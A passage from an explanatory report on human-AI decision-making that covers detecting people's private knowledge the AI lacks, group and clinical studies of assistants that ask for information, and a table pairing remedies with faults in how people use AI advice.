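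Detecting private knowledge is also easier than using it. In the earlier example of 100 cases, suppose the AI is equally sure of every answer and its errors are unrelated to the person's within each kind of case. The AI is then right about 94% of the time when the person agrees with it, but only 57% when they disagree. This gap shows that the person's answers contain information, but a team that had only the two answers should still follow the AI in every disagreement, and would get 80 cases right. To get 89 right, the team would need the person to mark the 20 cases where they know a telling fact.

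The method needs many past cases with known outcomes, and the decision must not have affected those outcomes. Diagnosing a collapsed lung meets this condition because the diagnosis doesn't change whether the lung has collapsed, but choosing a treatment fails it because the treatment changes what happens to the patient. The team also needs judgements that people made before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it could crowd out the knowledge the method is meant to detect.

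### Assistants that ask what people know

An assistant could ask people what they know about a case before recommending anything. Experiments with a one-to-one assistant that does this are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from studies of groups.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The experimenters divided 30 facts among the members so that each person's facts favoured the second-best city. In some groups, GPT-4o, which had no facts of its own about the cities, encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of the pros and cons.

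Groups with the AI mentioned about three more facts than groups without help, but their decisions were no better. Only 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups had counted the pros and cons they mentioned for each city, 63% of those with the AI and 60% of those without help would have chosen correctly. Many groups therefore had enough information but didn't use it well.

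AI guidance worked much better in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment, perhaps because the members of each three-person group started out favouring different candidates. In the city task, everyone started out preferring the same wrong answer, so a new fact had to change the whole group's mind.

An assistant also has to recognise when to ask. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) had language models choose whether to make a clinical decision, ask for more information or pass the case on. Given the same cases, two models made different choices 33.5% to 61.5% of the time, depending on the pair. In 105 cases where the model Qwen asked for information, the researchers compared targeted information with information chosen at random. Qwen then made a decision in 67.6% of the cases with targeted information and 57.1% with random information. It made a correct decision in 43.8% of all 105 cases with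 targeted information and 38.1% with random information. Both differences could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much it helps when an assistant states what it has not seen. Chen and colleagues warned their hiring participants, but the AI's reasoning still swayed them. An assistant that repeated such a warning beside each recommendation might have a different effect, but tests of that are hard to find too.

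Language models can also express doubt in words. Jain and colleagues cite 2024 research by Kim and colleagues as a sign that this may do more than a numerical confidence score to help people judge when to trust an AI. But an AI can only express doubt based on the information it has, so it would still sound sure that Meehl's man will go to the movies if it didn't know about his broken leg.

### Which remedy addresses which fault

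| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before showing advice | People don't think the case through for themselves | Takes time, and people may still abandon the judgement |
| Remind people what the AI lacks | People treat the AI's answer as complete | People must know what the missing fact is worth |
| Ask for an adjustment | People average two forecasts and add errors on public data | People must know what the algorithm already uses |
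| Show evidence without a verdict | The AI's verdict persuades people, or they double count its evidence | The benefit may disappear with practice |
| Adapt advice to the person's confidence | People ignore good advice when they are unsure | May reinforce confident mistakes |
| Test judgements among cases that look alike to the AI | The team overlooks what its experts know | Needs independent judgements and known outcomes |
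| Have the assistant ask what people know | People never mention a private fact | People may share the fact but not use it |
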